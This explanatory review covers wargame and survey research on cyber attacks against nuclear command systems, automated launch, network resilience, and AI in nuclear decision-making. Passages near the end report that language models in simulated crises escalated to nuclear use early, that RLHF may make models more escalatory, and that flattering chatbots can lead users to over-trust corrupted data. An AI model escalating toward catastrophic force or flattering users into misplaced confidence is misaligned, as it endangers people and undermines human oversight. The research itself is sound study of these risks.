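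In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error and did not pass the warning on. Petrov reported to people who could order a launch, whereas the team's commanders could launch on their own judgment. Schneider warns that the threat of cyber attack could itself push states into predelegation and other risky practices, such as loading warheads onto missiles and aircraft.

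The order would be even more dangerous if both sides gave it. Nearly all dual teams attacked Other State's NC3 in scenario 2. If Other State had given the same order, its commanders would have been required to respond to each successful attack with nuclear weapons.

Nobody knows how common such plans were. Schneider and colleagues rely on what teams wrote in their own words, and refer to "many teams" without giving a count. They quote four plans, all by vulnerable teams, but do not report how often control or exploit-only teams had the same idea. The plans show that the vulnerability led some players to consider giving up control, but not how much it raised the likelihood of doing so.

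The evidence is also weaker for automated launch than for predelegation. Schneider and colleagues conclude that players were willing to take humans out of the launch decision. But authority for "every nuclear site" could mean authority for the crew there, and a "dead hand" could include an officer, as Perimeter did. Another online team planned to "protect our NC3 by disabling to bring to an autonomous level", which might mean a machine that launches by itself or bases that operate without the network. The MIT team put "announce" in quotation marks, so it may have been planning a bluff.

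Automating launch would also be a strange response to hacking, because it gives the enemy another computer to attack, whereas predelegation moves the decision off the network. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a hacker could try to make an automated system fire or stop it from firing.

### Automated launch as a bargaining threat

The teams wanted to make sure that they could retaliate. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the journal version of the 2025 paper, studies another motive, making nuclear threats more believable. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite destruction. That prospect does not affect a computer's decision unless someone programs it to. A leader who hands the decision to a computer is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car, so that only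 the other driver can swerve.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, humans kept control of the launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack. Both groups were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

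The first study, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, and the second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. Each person read one version. For the second study, the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because it might have exaggerated the effect. The third study, in October 2024, surveyed 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). Because there were so few respondents, the researchers showed every MP both versions, in random order.

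| Effect of automating the threat | Public, first study | Public, second study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seemed more likely if NATO crossed the line | yes, by 12 points | yes | no (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Less support for crossing the line | yes | not statistically significant | yes, by about 9 points |
| Accidental nuclear use seemed more likely | yes, by 13 points | yes | no (28.2% against 26.3%) |

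Automation made the threat more believable to the public but not to MPs. MPs still became more willing to back down, but a nine-point change among 117 people is only about ten MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge and wanted to avoid the worst outcome, or may have thought an automated threat would make retreat easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes "meaningful but modest" and acknowledge the inconsistency.

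Respondents in the experiments read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the automated system. In practice, a rival could hardly verify such a system, and a government that benefits from the threat has a reason to bluff. The wargame teams that planned to tell Other State about their new launch orders would have had the same difficulty proving that the orders were real.

A government's motive for automating affects what it would build and how it would view the risks. A system meant to protect a second strike can retaliate even if the enemy has never heard of it, but one meant for bargaining is useless unless the enemy knows about it and thinks it might be real. Perimeter waited for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, whereas the system in the Estonian scenario would respond to conventional missiles and aircraft. The risk of accidents is only a drawback for a government that just wants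 to secure its second strike, but it can help a government in bargaining because it frightens the other side. Schwartz and Horowitz expect more secure second-strike forces to reduce the temptation to automate for protection, but a government that wants to win concessions would still have a reason to automate.

Some teams' plans combined the two motives. The dual team at the Naval War College wanted Other State to know about its order, so that it would deter a cyber attack as well as survive one. The MIT team went further with its second condition, losing the war, by threatening nuclear retaliation for a conventional defeat. That threat is closer to Putin's in the Estonian scenario than to Perimeter.

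## From the wargame to real nuclear networks and AI

Other researchers have cited *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, but searches in late 2026 found no published critique or replication, so the evidence linking exploits to nuclear use still appears to come from a single series of games. Schneider and colleagues put their replication files in Harvard's public data archive, so anyone can rerun the comparisons. The Hoover Institution has stopped collecting data from the game but still uses it in seminars and policy training.

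Schwartz and Horowitz cite the study in their 2025 paper on automated launch as evidence that vulnerabilities in a state's NC3 are dangerous. They also cite the rates of nuclear use among teams with an exploit, but those rates describe the attackers. The study supports their claim insofar as a weakness in one state's NC3 tempts the other state. But they were discussing the risk that someone hacks an automated launch system, which the game did not include.

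In her 2026 article in the Texas National Security Review, Schneider cites the 2023 study for the idea that uncertainty about cyber operations may be stabilising. She also writes that the wargames suggest an exploit is especially dangerous when it makes attackers overconfident that they can disable a second strike.

### What the authors recommend

Schneider and colleagues accept that no state can remove every cyber vulnerability, but they do not want nuclear arsenals to go back to floppy disks. They recommend networks that keep working when parts fail, with fewer central hubs, more dispersed nodes and more routes between the places that exercise control. They hope this design would also discourage attacks, because a government that doubts its exploit will disable the whole arsenal has less reason to use it.

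Extra routes for launch orders make an attacker less certain of cutting off the force. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of cutting any one route. The chance of cutting all of them falls to 73 per cent with three independent routes and about 35 per cent with ten. The benefit disappears if all the routes depend on the same component, since a single flaw could then cut them all.

The wargame supports this recommendation only indirectly, because every team with an exploit read the same promise that it would work. Teams without access attacked enemy NC3 much less often, though some still tried. More resilient networks would probably deter some attackers, but a desperate government might attack anyway.

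"Hacking Nuclear Stability" is less hopeful about a shared norm against cyber attacks on NC3. It argues that real states are likely to develop such weapons because players valued the exploit so highly, and it warns that agreement on restraint may be hard to reach. It also acknowledges that a government that held back would have no real way to verify that its adversaries were doing the same. Satellites can count missile silos, but a state that revealed an exploit to prove good faith would lose the ability to use it. A government that finds an intruder in its NC3 may not be able to tell whether the intruder came to spy or to prepare an attack.

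"Hacking Nuclear Stability" also recommends that states talk more directly about the dangers of automation, predelegation and digital manipulation, and develop a common understanding of how accidents could happen. This is easier to act on than a ban on exploits. A state that keeps tight control over its own launch procedures lowers the risk of an accident even if its rival does nothing.

### Which networks make such an attack possible

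In the handouts, the wargame's designers deliberately assumed a worst case in which one exploit could disable a whole launch system. In the 2026 article, Schneider asks what kind of network would make that possible. She treats a nuclear force as nodes, such as sensors, data centres, command posts and missiles, joined by links. A node with many links is a hub.

She starts from percolation theory, the study of how much of a network can disappear before the rest stops working as a whole. A network of many small nodes with several routes between them, like the internet in her example, can lose a large share of its nodes and still function, but one that depends on a few hubs may collapse after losing one or two. The internet comparison is limited because the result she cites concerns nodes removed at random, whereas an attacker would target the hubs.

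The other feature she considers is entanglement, meaning that nuclear and conventional forces share satellites, communications links or data centres. Combining the two features gives four types of network:

| | Few large hubs, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional networks entangled | highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
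| Nuclear and conventional networks separate | highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | most resilient to cyber attack, but least efficient and most expensive |

A separate network with few hubs makes deliberate use more likely because the attacker knows which system it is hitting and can expect wide and lasting damage. The wargame fits this case because Other State had a centralised NC3 and the exploit targeted only nuclear launch. The nuclear strikes by teams with the exploit fit Schneider's prediction, but every team faced the same kind of network, so the game cannot show that a more dispersed one would have made them more careful.

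If the hubs also serve conventional forces, an attacker may hit one to win a conventional battle and damage the victim's nuclear warning or communications in the process. The victim may then conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. With many small shared nodes, losing any one matters less, but the system is so complicated that an attack can have unforeseen effects. Schneider expects accidents to be most likely in this kind of network.

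The table implies that separating nuclear from conventional networks, a popular remedy, should reduce inadvertent escalation but would also make the nuclear network easier to single out for deliberate attack if it still depends on a few hubs. To get the full benefit, a state must also pay for more nodes and routes.

Cost is only one reason why states don't all build the most resilient type. A nuclear command system must carry out orders from the right people and nobody else, and having few command posts with few links helps to keep a rogue officer from launching. Extra nodes improve resilience but add people and machines to the chain. Schneider illustrates this in the Texas National Security Review podcast with the dog pictures she keeps in cloud storage. The company holds copies in several data centres, so she is unlikely to lose them, but there are also more places where someone could break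 in. Some systems, such as blockchains, are both dispersed and controlled, but they are slower and less efficient. The vulnerable teams that predelegated launch authority made an extreme trade of control for resilience, so that they could still retaliate if the capital was lost.

Real nuclear forces combine several of these types. Early warning once relied on a few satellites that did nothing else. Today it draws on many sensors, so losing one matters little, and some of them also track conventional forces or ordinary shipping. But their data flow into a few processing centres, which are much more attractive targets. Many arsenals, by contrast, have fewer missiles and aircraft than in the Cold War, and different weapons may depend on the same navigation system or type of computer chip. States choose to have few command posts. Schneider considers them the hardest targets to reach and the ones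 most likely to tempt an attacker into deliberate nuclear use.

She offers governments two main options. They can build duplicate hubs, which is safer but expensive, or defend the existing ones better, which is cheaper but relies on defences that nobody can prove will hold. A state that won't add command posts can at least connect the existing ones by several means, such as satellite, radio and cable. The military has cyber requirements for each weapon, but she asks who is responsible for checking how the weapon connects to the rest of the network.

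This makes the 2023 recommendation more specific, but the four cells are hypotheses. Schneider derives them from theory and a general description of nuclear forces, without measuring any country's network. The table also ranks the networks separately for each kind of nuclear use, so it doesn't show whether a deliberate strike in one cell is more or less likely than an accident in another.

### Corrupted data

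The exploit in the wargame cut a connection. Schneider now thinks the most likely and most dangerous cyber attack is one that leaves the system running but corrupts its information. Networks become harder to destroy as they spread out, but their users also have more trouble judging which parts to trust.

She explains the problem with a story from the early 2000s, when she was a young Air Force lieutenant in South Korea. Her job was to watch a screen and call the general if North Korean forces came south. When a track first appeared, a more experienced colleague told her that only a few sensors worked at that time of day and that they tended to malfunction in a known way. So she could dismiss one track and still believe the rest of the picture. With today's many sensors, she says, she would believe either everything or nothing.

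An operator who believes everything the system reports may report an attack that isn't happening, while one who believes nothing may ignore a real warning or decide that the enemy has taken over the system. Schneider is most concerned about accidents when forces are on alert or commanders hold launch authority, because that leaves little time to discover a mistake.

Her own article gives two reasons for doubt. Correct readings from many sensors can outweigh a false one, so an attacker would have to corrupt the data at the point where they are combined. She also notes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when they suspect a cyber vulnerability. The wargame cannot resolve this question because no team received false data.

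Schneider's 2026 statements also emphasize different risks. The article singles out data attacks because they could cause accidents, while in the podcast she says that deliberate escalation is, empirically, the most common path to war. Both claims can be true, since a data attack may be far easier to carry out than one that disables a command post, and the history of conventional wars is a weak guide to how a nuclear war would start.

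### What the study implies about AI

No AI system took part in the wargame. The closest the game came to AI was a proposal by a few vulnerable teams to automate launch. Any conclusion about AI from this study is therefore an inference from how people treated a cyber weapon and a cyber threat.

In 2023 Schneider and colleagues expected that as NC3 became more digital, centralised and automated, adversaries would be more likely to see its weaknesses as a chance to shift the balance of power. In the 2026 article Schneider sees both benefits and risks in AI. Machine learning can make warning more resilient by combining data from many sensors and filling gaps when some of them fail. But it also encourages states to gather their data in central hubs, and after even a small manipulation, operators who don't understand the algorithms may stop trusting everything the hub produces.

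In the podcast she adds another idea that she says is not in the article and belongs in "the next paper". She thinks developers are building AI in a way that gives users confidence, and says Google's Gemini "tells me how amazing I am". If an attacker feeds false data to such a system, its users may accept the result with too much confidence.

Here, the AI keeps people trusting it when they shouldn't, which is nearly the reverse of the danger in the article, where corrupted data make people stop trusting the system. The idea applies best to staff who use a chatbot to summarise intelligence or compare options, since software that classifies missile tracks doesn't flatter its users. People can also rely heavily on a weapon without being flattered, as most wargame teams with the exploit used it after reading about it on a sheet of paper. An experiment could test Schneider's suggestion by giving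 teams the same corrupted intelligence through a flattering assistant, a neutral one or a written briefing.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, studied AI more directly in crisis games it ran in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the games randomly varied what players knew about a rival great power's integration of AI, with no observable effect on their strategy. Information about a rival's general level of AI may be too vague to change a decision, whereas the exploit in Schneider's game was a specific weapon with a stated effect. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls on governments and funders to support more experimental wargames on AI and nuclear decisions.

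*Human vs. machine* (2024), led by the computer scientist Max Lamparth and co-written by Schneider, compared expert players with language models in wargame simulations. Schneider told The Record that a model whose responses mostly resemble human ones may still "go nuclear early in a conflict", as some of their work had found. The study is now mainly of historical interest because developers have since replaced the models it tested with far more capable ones.

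In a 2026 preprint, *AI arms and influence*, Payne set newer frontier models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. A commentary in War on the Rocks finds one of its hypotheses reasonable: that reinforcement learning from human feedback may make models more prone to escalate. In this common training method, developers adjust a model according to people's ratings of its answers. Such simulations help show what advice a model might give, but not whether a human leader would follow it.

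### AI in nuclear command in late 2026

The published accounts describe AI mostly as a tool for analysis before a nuclear decision. None describes an AI system with authority to launch.

US early-warning systems already detect and track possible missile launches semi-automatically, but human operators still interpret the results (Agahi, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, 2026). In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to combine information from satellites, radar and other sources and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi also describes how AI could recognise a faulty sensor before anyone mistakes its output for an attack. If these tools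 work, they would make a false alarm like the one Petrov faced in 1983 less likely, but they would also give attackers who want to corrupt the data a new target.

It is harder to say how much of this the nuclear forces already use. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help interpret huge streams of data. Daryl Kimball quotes him in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) and warns that faster operations may weaken human oversight. Yet Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Both accounts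 can be true if Strategic Command uses AI heavily for analysis while the Pentagon gives low priority to building it into nuclear operations.

The United States is modernising NC3 while it replaces all three legs of its nuclear force (missiles, submarines and bombers). Correll called this a "once-in-every-other-generation" effort in August, as Salem (2026) reported in *STRATCOM*. Choices about the new equipment will last for decades.

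Scharre and Depp mention using AI to protect NC3 from cyber attack, which bears directly on the wargame. Attackers are turning to AI too. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic with evidence that states and other groups had tried to use advanced AI for cyber activities.

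Offensive cyber capability seems to be growing, but this does not show that anyone can breach NC3. This growth could still lead a government to overestimate what its own cyber forces can do, as some wargame teams may have done.

### Commitments to human control

In November 2024 China and the United States publicly agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp welcome this as a first step that leaves much work to do.

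A year later, on 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command. According to the United Nations, the Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over NC3, including systems that contain AI, until they eliminate nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea) and the other three abstained (China, India and Pakistan). General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

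The resolution covers the whole command system, not only the final launch decision, so a country that voted against it does not necessarily support letting machines launch nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to the Trump administration's general opposition to international controls on AI. The Assembly placed the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, in 2026.

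Even a firm promise of human control would not specify what the human must be able to do. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that a leader may depend on AI-generated assessments or have too little time to check them. It calls for regular independent reviews of how AI could contribute to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly recommends that security agreements turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

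The wargame suggests two further gaps in a promise of human control. A state could make that promise and still adopt the Naval War College team's order to retaliate for a cyber attack on NC3, because a commander with predelegated authority is human. Human players also made every decision to use nuclear weapons in the study, so a rule that keeps machines out of the launch decision would have prevented none of them.
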